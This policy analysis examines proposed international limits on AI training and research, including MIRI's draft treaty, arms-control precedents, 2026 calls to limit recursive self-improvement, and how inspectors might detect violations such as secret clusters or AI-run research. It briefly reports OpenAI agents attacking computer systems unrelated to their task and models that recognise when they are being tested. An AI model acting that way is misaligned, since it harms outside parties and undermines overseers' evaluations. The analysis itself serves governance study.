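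### Limits on training

The draft starts with the training of new models and measures each training run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations by a computer.

| Total computing in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | Allowed without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Allowed only with approval and monitoring |
| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |

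For a training run in the middle range, a government would have to submit the code and an estimate of the computation required, and give the technical body supervised access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The code could use only techniques on an approved list.

The upper limit is deliberately low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded the limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models. Many are free to download, so no government could recall them, but the 10^23 limit would stop anyone from modifying them heavily. The technical body could make exceptions for technologies such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

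To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals own that many. At half its top speed for low-precision arithmetic, an H100 does about 10^15 operations a second. Sixteen of them would reach the lower threshold in

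10^22 / (16 × 10^15) = 625,000 seconds,

or about a week. Reaching 10^24 FLOP would take a hundred times as long, about two years. Someone with 16 unmonitored chips could train a small model quickly but would find a banned one impractical.

### Why the draft also restricts research

These limits would become less effective as training methods improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of AI capability has been falling to a third of its previous level every year. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10^26 FLOP to train today. At that rate, it would take only 10^24 FLOP after

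log(100) / log(3) ≈ 4.2 years,

and would no longer break the ban. After another 4.2 years it would take 10^22 FLOP, and nobody would need approval to train it.

The technical body could lower the thresholds every year, but it would also have to lower the limit on unmonitored chips. If the limit were divided by three each year, it would fall from 16 H100s to about 0.2 of an H100 after four years (16 / 3^4). MIRI estimates that an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so inspectors would be monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

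Progress is also uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of average progress. That average comes from a period when people did nearly all the research. *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), a statement by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, cites evidence from the evaluation group METR that AI has made development nearly twice as fast. If algorithms improved at twice the old rate, the 4.2 years would shrink to about two.

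The draft cites the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for its training limits and says the treaty hindered the development of larger warheads "at least somewhat". That assessment is generous, since American designers got around the limit by testing at reduced yield. AI researchers do something similar when they try a new method on small models and extrapolate to large ones. A limit on training runs would leave those small experiments legal, so there is good reason to doubt that it would work alone.

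### Controlled and prohibited research

Article VIII of the draft therefore restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities towards superintelligence or drastically cut the computing it needs
- ways to spread training across many sites, or otherwise evade the limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

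Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal as long as it did not advance general capabilities. A hospital could develop a better system for reading X-rays, but if its engineers found a way for any model to learn from a tenth of the data, that work would count as restricted research.

The draft divides restricted research into two categories. Governments would have to monitor "controlled" research and make it available for international review, and prevent "prohibited" research. They also could not help anyone else do prohibited research, whether by funding, hosting, teaching or publishing it. The draft leaves the decision about which research belongs in each category to the Research Controls division, part of the technical body in which every member country would have a representative.

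The division could also change the definitions later. Either the United States or China could veto a change, but in an emergency the head of the technical body could impose one for 30 days without asking them. This flexibility would avoid a problem that damaged the ABM Treaty, whose parties argued for years over whether wording from 1972 covered space-based lasers. But governments would be agreeing to restrictions they had not yet seen, and most would have no veto.

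Under Article IX, each government would need an agency to tell researchers what was restricted, punish violations severely enough to deter them, and provide a secure way to report accidental discoveries. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. To check on each other, the United States and China would interview researchers, track their job changes and place auditors in high-risk organisations.

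These checks suit research done by people. When AI systems do the research, the work is inference (running an existing model), but the draft mainly restricts training. Scher and colleagues thought this acceptable in August 2025 because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance AI research much. They warned that once AI could automate a substantial part of its own development, governments would have to control inference too, by more invasive means. A year later, OpenAI's research agents were running for three times as many hours as its human researchers worked. Negotiators using this draft now would probably have to add the controls that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

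### Precedents from secrecy law and biology

The draft's precedents for Article VIII are mostly American laws about information. The oldest is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made most information about producing nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen worked it out independently. Lawyers call such information "born secret". In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether the "born secret" doctrine violates freedom of speech.

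Export controls can apply to researchers who never leave the country. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company may need a licence to share controlled technology with a foreign employee in the same building. Until 1996 the United States also restricted the export of cryptography by classing it as a defence article. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, government agencies can forbid inventors to publish, disclose or use their inventions. They have issued hundreds of these orders for patents related to cryptography.

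These laws show that a government can restrict private research and punish violators. But their purpose was very different from Article VIII's. The United States kept nuclear designs secret so that its own laboratories could keep improving weapons while other countries fell behind, and American weapons research flourished under the Atomic Energy Act. Secrecy also makes verification harder, because a rival can't confirm that a laboratory has stopped work if that work is secret by law.

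The 1975 Asilomar conference in California is a better match, since the scientists there agreed to forgo some experiments. They were worried about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, and their voluntary guidelines ruled out work such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms. Article VIII would require much more, because AI companies would have to give up the work on which they compete, while the biologists gave up only a small part of a young field. American authorities also relaxed the rules within a few years as the fears faded. Asilomar could not restrain governments that wanted the forbidden knowledge for weapons, and the Soviet Union was taking up genetic engineering in its secret biological weapons programme at about the same time.

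The arms control treaties are evidence that hostile governments can accept limits on improving weapons when each can observe the other's compliance. They offer little support for Article VIII, because the test bans, SALT II and the ABM Treaty did not restrict laboratory research.

The draft's domestic precedents restrict research but are not agreements between rivals, while the US-Soviet treaties left research alone. The 2015 Iran deal came closest to restricting research by agreement between rivals, but Scher and colleagues do not list it among their precedents for Article VIII. It would only partly support their case, because inspectors could count rotors but had little chance of finding a forbidden computer model. Iran was also a single country under heavy sanctions, which neither the United States nor China would be.

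### What the calls of 2026 ask for

Many more people called for limits on recursive self-improvement (RSI) in 2026, when AI systems began to do much of AI research. Their demands range from safety tests to an outright ban, though their statements can sound alike.

The least demanding proposal has the most powerful supporters. On 21 September, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the office of Finland's president. The signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission, but nobody from the United States or China. The document calls for mandatory tests and independent evaluation of companies' models before release, and for governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, enable verification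 and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

This is a request for testing and disclosure. It contains no ban, cap or pause, and it does not mention RSI. Crossing its capability thresholds would only trigger a meeting. Seven weeks later, the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) opened by affirming a shared interest in building advanced AI that is safe and "widely available to all".

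In June Anthropic raised the possibility of a conditional pause. Its *When AI Builds Itself* warned that if AI systems could fully build their own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of them. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that the company wanted AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case that happened. Anthropic did not offer to stop first.

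Three AI governance groups, including the French safety centre CeSIA, issued AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) during the UN General Assembly on 24 September. It urges governments to limit recursive self-improvement (RSI) "until it can be done safely". Companies currently set their own limits and judge whether they have kept to them. The groups want governments to replace these company limits with a common threshold that independent experts can verify, and to open negotiations on it immediately. They also want an authority that could make developers show that their most capable systems are safe, including those used only internally.

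The statement does not propose a level for the threshold. The threshold could apply to the share of research that AI systems do, how long they work without a person checking them, or how fast models improve. Governments could therefore endorse the statement and still disagree about almost everything that a treaty would have to specify.

The Future of Life Institute signed the statement and then went further. In *We must pressure AI companies*, a reply to the heads of state, the institute's policy director, Brakel (2026), wanted countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers had found out how to make it safe. He credited the demand to Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief. The demand is close to a pause, although "limit" would let companies keep some automated research. Brakel did not make the limit depend on a treaty. He treated an agreement between the United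 States and China as a later step and asked governments to invest in the hardware to verify one.

The Future of Life Institute called for a ban in a statement on 18 November. Its president, Anthony Aguirre, said that Anthropic should "immediately stop the drive for RSI" (recursive self-improvement) and support binding laws that would make its competitors stop too.

### A waiting period for new models

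In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive made a milder but much more precise proposal (Amodei, 2026). He wrote in September that companies should pursue recursive self-improvement (RSI) "very carefully, if at all". He was alarmed that AI progress had sped up sharply since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress among democratic countries and then seeking an understanding with authoritarian ones. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

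On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the legal wait would be 60 to 90 days. Anthropic would start with a voluntary 14-day wait and would also delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

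Amodei's rule would impose a delay, a little like the timetable that kept Iran from testing larger groups of IR-6 centrifuges until 2024. But the arms control treaties restricted work on a better weapon, whereas his rule would let a company finish a better model and then restrict one use of it.

The philosopher's question of what counts as safe enough can wait, because the arithmetic already shows how much the rule would achieve. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is scathing about the 14 days. He supposes that six more generations of models would separate the start of RSI from dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's voluntary wait would then add at most

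6 × 14 = 84 days.

A legal wait of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days (about 12 to 18 months). Amodei said in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The law he proposes could just about provide that much time, but his company's experiment could not. Both figures are upper bounds, because the company's researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

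### The United States and China

Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, signed the September call. But after President Xi's state visit to the United States that month, the US government announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei welcomed the channel.

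Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, 2026) notes that no written statement after the talks included this promise.

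The two governments have a place to talk and a way to warn each other about accidents. They have announced no limit on training, chips or research, and no definition of recursive self-improvement (RSI). The promise about military decisions concerns how armed forces use AI and would not slow improvement of the technology.

MIRI suggests that the United States and China work toward its draft agreement in stages. They would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels between officials and give advance notice of major training runs. Only after that would they negotiate limits. The incident channel would be one of the early steps. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls on chips. Chinese officials may well see that as an offer to slow down together while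 the United States stays ahead, much as Soviet officials saw American proposals on MIRVs.

### The case against restricting AI research

Some of the loudest criticism has been about Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to go public at a valuation near $1 trillion days before its June appeal. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* quotes David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, who accused the company of warning about recursive self-improvement and then racing ahead. The AI researcher Gary Marcus thought Anthropic was promoting an option it did not plan to take.

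These are fair reasons to distrust a company that offers to regulate itself, but they do not show that a limit would be a mistake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Sacks's. He thinks regulation can change what companies find profitable, and that the industry should not write it.

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, objects to restriction itself. He worries that if only the leading company can use its best model for AI research, its lead and its power will grow. He would rather open up RSI to as many people as possible than slow it down. For those who do want to slow it, he suggested the company with the top model stop using it for frontier research and give everyone else access. He thought the frontier would then stay where it was "by definition", but that doesn't follow, since a rival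 could use the model to build a better one. Still, his worry about power applies to many limits, including any treaty that let two governments decide which research the rest of the world may do.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the system their draft would create to track chips and researchers. They argue that the present course is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. This argument is strongest if superintelligence is near. If it is far off or impossible, the world would have built the surveillance for little benefit.

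Amodei supports slowing down but opposes a pause, which he calls infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he expects great benefits from it, especially in medicine. Scher and colleagues partly agree, estimating that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the United States and China would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else did. They conclude that the agreement has to be global. Amodei sees the difficulty of reaching a global agreement as a reason to slow down rather than pause.

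Some also argue that restrictions would hold back safety, much as Wohlstetter argued about nuclear weapons. Amodei calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and says that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could have learned too little from the models of that time. Some companies also hope that AI systems will do much of the research on making AI safe, which requires systems capable enough to do it.

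Scher and colleagues think this plan might work but call it a gamble. Early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones may be too dangerous to trust with it. Their draft would allow safety research that does not advance general capabilities and would leave existing models available for study. The draft would still rule out some useful work, because a better training method can make a model both more obedient and more capable.

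## Whether restricted AI research can be defined and detected

Each of the earlier limits applied to a physical event, whether an explosion, a missile flight, a field test or a spinning rotor. Designers could calculate for years without breaking the rules, but their calculations could not fully replace the event. In AI research, the computation is itself the test. To find out whether a new training method works, a researcher trains a model with it on a computer, and if the experiment succeeds, the researcher can use the result at once.

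MIRI's draft treaty would restrict some AI research. For that to work, negotiators would have to define the restricted research, and inspectors would have to be able to detect it.

### One training method, from idea to release

Suppose AI agents at a company devise a better way to set the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes after each batch of training text. The method takes a few lines of code. So far the agents have only run an existing model, without any training.

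They then try the idea on a very small language model. In *AutoScientists* (2026), for example, teams of agents improved the training of such a model through five-minute experiments, each on one H100. The score was the number of bits the model used to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. Three teams working at once needed 34 experiments to reach a score that a single agent reached after 65. Fortune (2026) describes a similar trial by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whose agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

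At 10^15 operations a second, a five-minute run on an H100 takes

300 × 10^15 = 3 × 10^17 FLOP.

Seven hundred such runs add up to 2.1 × 10^20 FLOP, about 2% of the level at which MIRI's draft would require approval for a single training run.

A change that helps one model may not help another, so the agents try again at a larger size. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) gives the cost of one such trial. Training a model with 486 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 8 billion tokens (fragments of words) takes about 45 hours on one B200, a newer Nvidia chip. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so this trial needs

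6 × 486 million × 8 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP.

This is still less than 1/400 of the draft's approval level. If the gain holds up, the company runs a few much bigger trials and then trains its next full-size model with the new method. It releases the model to customers and uses it in the next round of research.

Rules modelled on the earlier agreements would catch different parts of this work:

| Step | Like the test bans: no training run above a set size | Like the ABM Treaty: laboratory work legal, field tests banned | Like the Iran deal: new prototypes need approval |
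|---|---|---|---|
| Agents devise the method | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Five-minute experiments | Allowed | Allowed | Needs approval, if a tiny model counts as a prototype |
| Larger trial models | Banned only above the size limit | Unclear | Needs approval |
| Full-size training and release | Banned | Banned, at the latest on release | Needs approval |

The size limit is the easiest of these rules to check, because very large training runs need very large data centres. But the agents could still find the method and do most of the testing below the limit.

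AI research has no outdoor stage like the ABM Treaty's field tests. Negotiators could treat a model's first use by customers as its field test, but a company could finish a model and use it for its own research without releasing it. They could instead count every large trial model as a prototype, but they would then need a size limit to define "large".

An approval rule like the Iran deal's would catch the most research. The deal could leave simulation unrestricted because a simulated centrifuge cannot enrich uranium. But a small language model is a working model rather than a simulation, so it gives the agents a real measurement. The rule would therefore have to start either with five-minute runs on single chips, which would be extremely hard to monitor, or later, when the agents had already learned much of what they wanted to know.

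### Defining a forbidden improvement

MIRI's draft would restrict methods that drastically cut the computing a general-purpose model needs. An 11% improvement does not sound drastic. But if agents found one every month and the gains multiplied, training would be

1.11^12 ≈ 3.5

times as efficient after a year. That is slightly more than the threefold annual gain that MIRI cites.

The gains from separate improvements overlap. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports a measured 7.9-fold gain from combining several well-known improvements, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have given a 21.7-fold gain. A rule that judged each change on its own could therefore be too lenient, and one that multiplied the claimed gains could be too strict.

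SALT II addressed improvement in small steps by comparing every missile with those tested by May 1979. An AI rule could likewise compare new methods with a fixed reference method, but the choice of reference could decide the result. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models of one modern type. Measured against the LSTM, an older design that the transformer replaced, these models become about 63% more efficient each year. But they are always about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so their annual improvement by that measure is zero.

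Negotiators could specify the reference method, the model size and the test text in an annex. The annex would be long, but so was the one in the Iran nuclear deal. The harder problem is that some methods help only large models, so a method could pass a small test and later prove very powerful. Inspectors might therefore have to run an experiment to find out whether it was forbidden.

Restricting an activity would be simpler than restricting an effect. A treaty could require approval before anyone trains a general-purpose language model with code that is not on an approved list, as MIRI's draft does for medium-sized runs. Inspectors could then decide most cases by reading the code. If the rule also applied to small runs, it would cover many harmless student projects.

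It could also miss progress that comes from better data or from further training of an existing model. In *Athanor* (2026), an agent starts with a raw language model, diagnoses its weaknesses and chooses which training experiments to run, improving six abilities at once. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects data improvements to be hard to define and classify. He examines how governments could verify compliance with a research ban but leaves open which research the ban should cover.

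### How many chips an idea takes

Definitions would matter less if important experiments always used too much computing to hide. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines how much computing researchers used for past advances. It covers 36 innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. For each innovation, Barnett added up the operations in the experiments reported in the original paper and noted the capacity of the hardware.

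About half of the innovations needed less hardware than eight H100s. A limit on total operations at the level needed to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would also have allowed about half. Nine of the 36 took almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of Barnett's examples were remarkably small:

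| Innovation | What it does | Total FLOP | Hardware, in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into word fragments | 9 × 10^18 | 0.02 |
| Transformer | The design behind today's language models | 4 × 10^19 | 0.09 |
| FlashAttention | Speeds up a central step in the transformer | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| ZeRO | Divides a model's memory needs among many chips | Negligible | 50 |

MIRI's draft would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, twice the hardware limit that Barnett considered. Of these four innovations, it would have stopped only ZeRO. At full use, 16 H100s could do all the computing for the original transformer paper in

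(4 × 10^19) / (16 × 10^15) = 2,500 seconds,

or about 42 minutes.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, concluded that limits on computing alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His result supports MIRI's view that a treaty would have to restrict research as well as chips. It also suggests that much of the restricted research could continue below the threshold at which MIRI's draft treaty would monitor chips.

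The figures probably understate the computing that the research took, because they leave out failed experiments, later work to confirm a method and anything that companies kept secret. The total computing used to develop an innovation has also grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the hardware capacity by about 2.1. If those trends continue, the median innovation in 2028 will need around 1,000 H100s, and a cap of 16 would be much more restrictive. But researchers may have used more chips partly because they had more, and a cap would give them good reason to use fewer.

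Others reply that researchers have to prove many ideas at a large scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs in a series of small experiments. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets, they estimated that the move from LSTMs to early transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 352.

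A better balance between the size of a model and the amount of training text also helped large models most, and contributed a factor of 3.7. The other improvements they counted came to only 2.6. Because the factors multiply, the researchers compared their logarithms:

log(352 × 3.7) / log(352 × 3.7 × 2.6) ≈ 0.88.

The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. They infer that limits on computing would make such methods less useful and also harder to discover, because a major advance can look unimpressive in a small experiment.

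The estimate relies heavily on extrapolation. The largest transformer trained for it had 29 million parameters, and it does not cover innovations after 2023 or the reinforcement learning that has since become important. The transformer is also on Barnett's list. Its inventors used less than a tenth of an H100's capacity, and their small experiments already showed a sizeable advantage. Small experiments can therefore reveal a method even when most of its value comes from its use in large models. A cap would be better at preventing the discovery of methods that look useless until someone tries them at scale, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

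Researchers also disagree about how much a shortage of computing power would hold back automated AI research in general, and Scher notes that the public evidence is inconclusive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts that better algorithms may have to wait for more computing power, but suggests that past methods may have favoured large models because companies were building ever larger ones.

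The company in the example could therefore probably find its new method with a handful of chips, but it would want to test the method on many more before relying on it for its next model. Inspectors would be most likely to notice the research during those larger tests.

### Catching a violator

Scher considers three kinds of violator. A government might run a secret project with skilled security and data centres that inspectors do not know about. Established AI companies have the most expertise, but they mostly obey the law and inspectors know who they are. Rogue academics and other researchers with few resources would probably make slow progress, unless one of them found an entirely new approach.

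He lists 28 ways to detect or prevent violations, in four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, international search warrants |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Automated code review, resident auditors, advance review of research plans |
| Use of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of inference |
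| Spread of dangerous systems and methods | 3 | Keeping models that can do AI research, and the methods behind them, from spreading |

Scher has the most confidence in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for detecting covert projects, and both are well established. The US financial regulator, for example, offers whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could also offer asylum to a whistleblower's family.

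He prefers automated methods for declared companies. An AI system could read all of a company's code and report only whether any of it looked like restricted research, so inspectors would not have to see the company's secrets. Another could monitor inference and flag AI systems that were reasoning about forbidden research or writing code for it. Either way, outsiders would need proof that the checks covered everything and that the reviewing system was reliable, and nobody can yet provide that with much confidence.

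He also wants inspectors to review the code for training runs on monitored clusters, to see whether it uses any significant new method. This would probably be the most useful check in the example above. The agents could have developed their learning-rate method anywhere, but the company could not openly use it in a large training run without explaining where it came from. The check would make secret research less valuable even if inspectors had missed it.

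Independent tests of finished models could also help detect violations. If governments have restricted training and research, models should improve slowly, and an unexplained jump in abilities would suggest a violation. But AI researchers are poor at predicting how a change in training will affect a model's abilities, and some models can now distinguish tests from ordinary use. A surprising score could therefore justify an investigation but would not prove a violation.

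Scher ranked these mechanisms by informal judgement, without trials, and says he is uncertain how easy verification would be. He is clear that secret data centres are the worst problem. Inspectors can review code and monitor chips only at sites they know about, and he says he knows of no way to reliably find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommended tracking AI chips from the factory onwards, because the supply chain is narrow and a data centre can be hard to recognise. Inspectors could start by visiting known sites, counting chips and installing cameras. Chips that report their own location would be less intrusive, but would need better protection against tampering. Most of the tools in the study needed years of further research.

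As with Iran's rotors, later counts would be only as accurate as the first inventory. That inventory would be a much bigger job than Iran's because companies have already sold AI chips all over the world. Even a small gap could matter, since some of the innovations Barnett studied needed very little hardware.

### When copied models do the research

Researchers have also been scarce. Scher puts the number relevant to advanced AI at thousands or tens of thousands, so governments could plausibly interview many of them and notice if a group of leading experts disappeared into a secret project. A ban would also deter research, since few people would want to risk prison and investors would avoid illegal work. Scher guesses that total effort on such research would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative.

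That guess assumes that people do the research. Someone with a capable research model can run as many copies of it as the available chips allow. They don't have to recruit the copies, and the threat of prison doesn't deter them from working. Scher points out that once research is automated, a secret project may need only computing power, rather than both computing power and experts.

Whistleblowing would suffer most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person in a secret project has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 100 people, the chance that at least one does so is

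1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 87%.

If AI systems replace all but five of them, it falls to

1 − 0.98^5 ≈ 10%.

Real people do not decide independently, and a secret data centre also needs builders, electricians and suppliers who might talk, but far fewer people would understand what the project was for.

Automation would make some checks easier. A declared company can keep complete records of what its AI agents do, and reading all of them raises fewer legal and moral objections than reading everything its employees write. Governments could also require companies to train models to refuse restricted research, or allow chips to run only approved models. Scher thinks these measures might help, but that current versions are not robust. Inference needs relatively few chips, so monitoring would give high confidence only if it covered nearly all chips.

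The timing of an agreement therefore matters a great deal. Scher wants to prevent the development of models that can automate AI research, or at least stop them from spreading, which would have been much easier before 2026. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* did report in October that agents could run complex experiments but still struggled to choose changes that brought meaningful improvements. If that remains true, monitoring human experts is still useful. But OpenAI's agents already do research tasks that would take a skilled person days, so negotiators can't assume that agents will keep struggling to choose useful changes.

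The same research could also reduce the need for experiments. It uses a language model to predict how a proposed change would turn out, which takes far less compute than training a model to find out. Accurate predictions about past experiments do not guarantee accurate predictions about new methods. But if the predictions become reliable, researchers will need fewer training runs, and inspectors will have less to detect.

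### Biological weapons, the closest parallel

Political scientists who compared two dozen weapons technologies found that two properties do much to explain how hard a limit is to verify. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones. Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Inspectors have to look closely when military and civilian uses look alike, and if the technology is also widely used, a close inspection reveals much that has nothing to do with the treaty.

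The naval powers of the 1920s could limit warships without inspectors because warships were easy to tell from merchant ships. Civilian and military uranium enrichment look alike, but few other industries depend on enrichment, so governments could accept inspections. Arms control treaties have almost never covered technologies that are widely used and whose civilian and military versions are hard to tell apart, such as drones and cyber weapons. The researchers put AI in this group.

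Their analysis concerned limits on military AI. A ban on certain AI research would cover civilian and military work alike, so inspectors would not have to tell the two apart. They would still have to distinguish forbidden research from the enormous amount of other work done on AI chips, and close inspection would be just as unwelcome because so many industries use AI. The chips themselves are a more promising target, since advanced AI chips are fairly easy to recognise and few companies can make them.

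Like AI, modern biotechnology is widely used, and its military uses are hard to distinguish from its civilian ones, but governments agreed on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Its ban covers biological agents that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" and doesn't mention research. According to *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, a British draft of July 1969 would have banned research aimed at producing such weapons, but American and Soviet diplomats left the word "research" out of the final text.

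Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, suggests that the treaty may have left research out of its ban because civilian research is difficult to tell from military research, and because a country can develop a weapon inside a research laboratory. Governments have never agreed on a precise line between biological research and development. The parties to the ABM Treaty had the same problem with lasers, but they could at least argue about tests that satellites might see.

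The line between permitted and banned research was even harder to draw when it depended on intent. When the United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, it kept the right to study offensive uses of an agent when defending against them required it. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions* describes its author's attempt in 1970 to separate offensive from defensive research. He thought it might be possible, but mainly for someone who already knew or suspected the purpose of the whole national programme, which he later admitted was circular.

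AI negotiators could avoid part of that difficulty by defining forbidden research by its measured effects, despite the problems with reference methods and scale. A method that cuts the cost of training by two-thirds does so whatever its inventor intended. Biology is easier to inspect in other ways. In 1993 a US military intelligence centre listed forty features that could help to distinguish a weapons facility from a legitimate one, including refrigerated bunkers, waste treatment and air pressure. A forbidden AI experiment can use the same building, chips and cooling as a permitted one. However, AI chips can at least in principle be counted, because they don't multiply as microbes do.

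The convention has no inspectors to look for any of these features. Goldblat notes that members do not have to declare which laboratories could develop biological weapons or what agents they hold, and that national technical means are of little use. A government that suspects cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can block an investigation. The Soviet Union falsely declared that it had no such weapons.

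Later attempts to add verification have not succeeded. In 2001 the United States withdrew its support for a draft inspection protocol. One reason, according to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, was that American officials thought the protocol would give the false impression that an international body could verify compliance. A bad inspection system can make cheating safer by reassuring everyone else, but the decision left the convention with almost no means of checking compliance. *Guarding Against Catastrophic Biological Risks* counted three full-time staff in its support unit.

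The ban is still widely supported, with 189 member states according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. Governments have discussed how to strengthen it for the past four years, including through better verification. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that governments had five negotiating days left after their August session to finish their recommendations for a 2027 review conference.

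## Whether states and companies would accept and keep such limits

Even if inspectors could detect forbidden AI research, governments would accept a limit only if they expected to gain more from it than from continuing the research. In the earlier cases the gains were fairly concrete. Neither superpower could build a missile defence that would stop a full attack, so under the ABM Treaty each gave up something it could not have had soon, and in return its rival stayed vulnerable. Maurer (2018) argues in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that the Nixon administration used the treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. American supporters of a test ban hoped to preserve their country's lead, and Iran wanted relief from sanctions.

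The United States and China would mainly gain time from an agreement to limit AI research. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, argues that people need time more than chips, energy or money to keep AI under control. But this shared benefit is harder to bargain with than sanctions relief, because neither side can withhold it from the other without losing it too. Washington's most obvious offer to Beijing is access to advanced chips, which would also make China better at the research the agreement was meant to slow.

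The United States and China would also start from unequal positions. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

### If the lead could last

Some people think seven months could be enough to win permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI systems rapidly improve themselves. In those months the leader might go from roughly human-level systems to far superhuman ones, then use them to stay ahead and overcome even a nuclear-armed rival. President Trump has expressed a similar view, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026).

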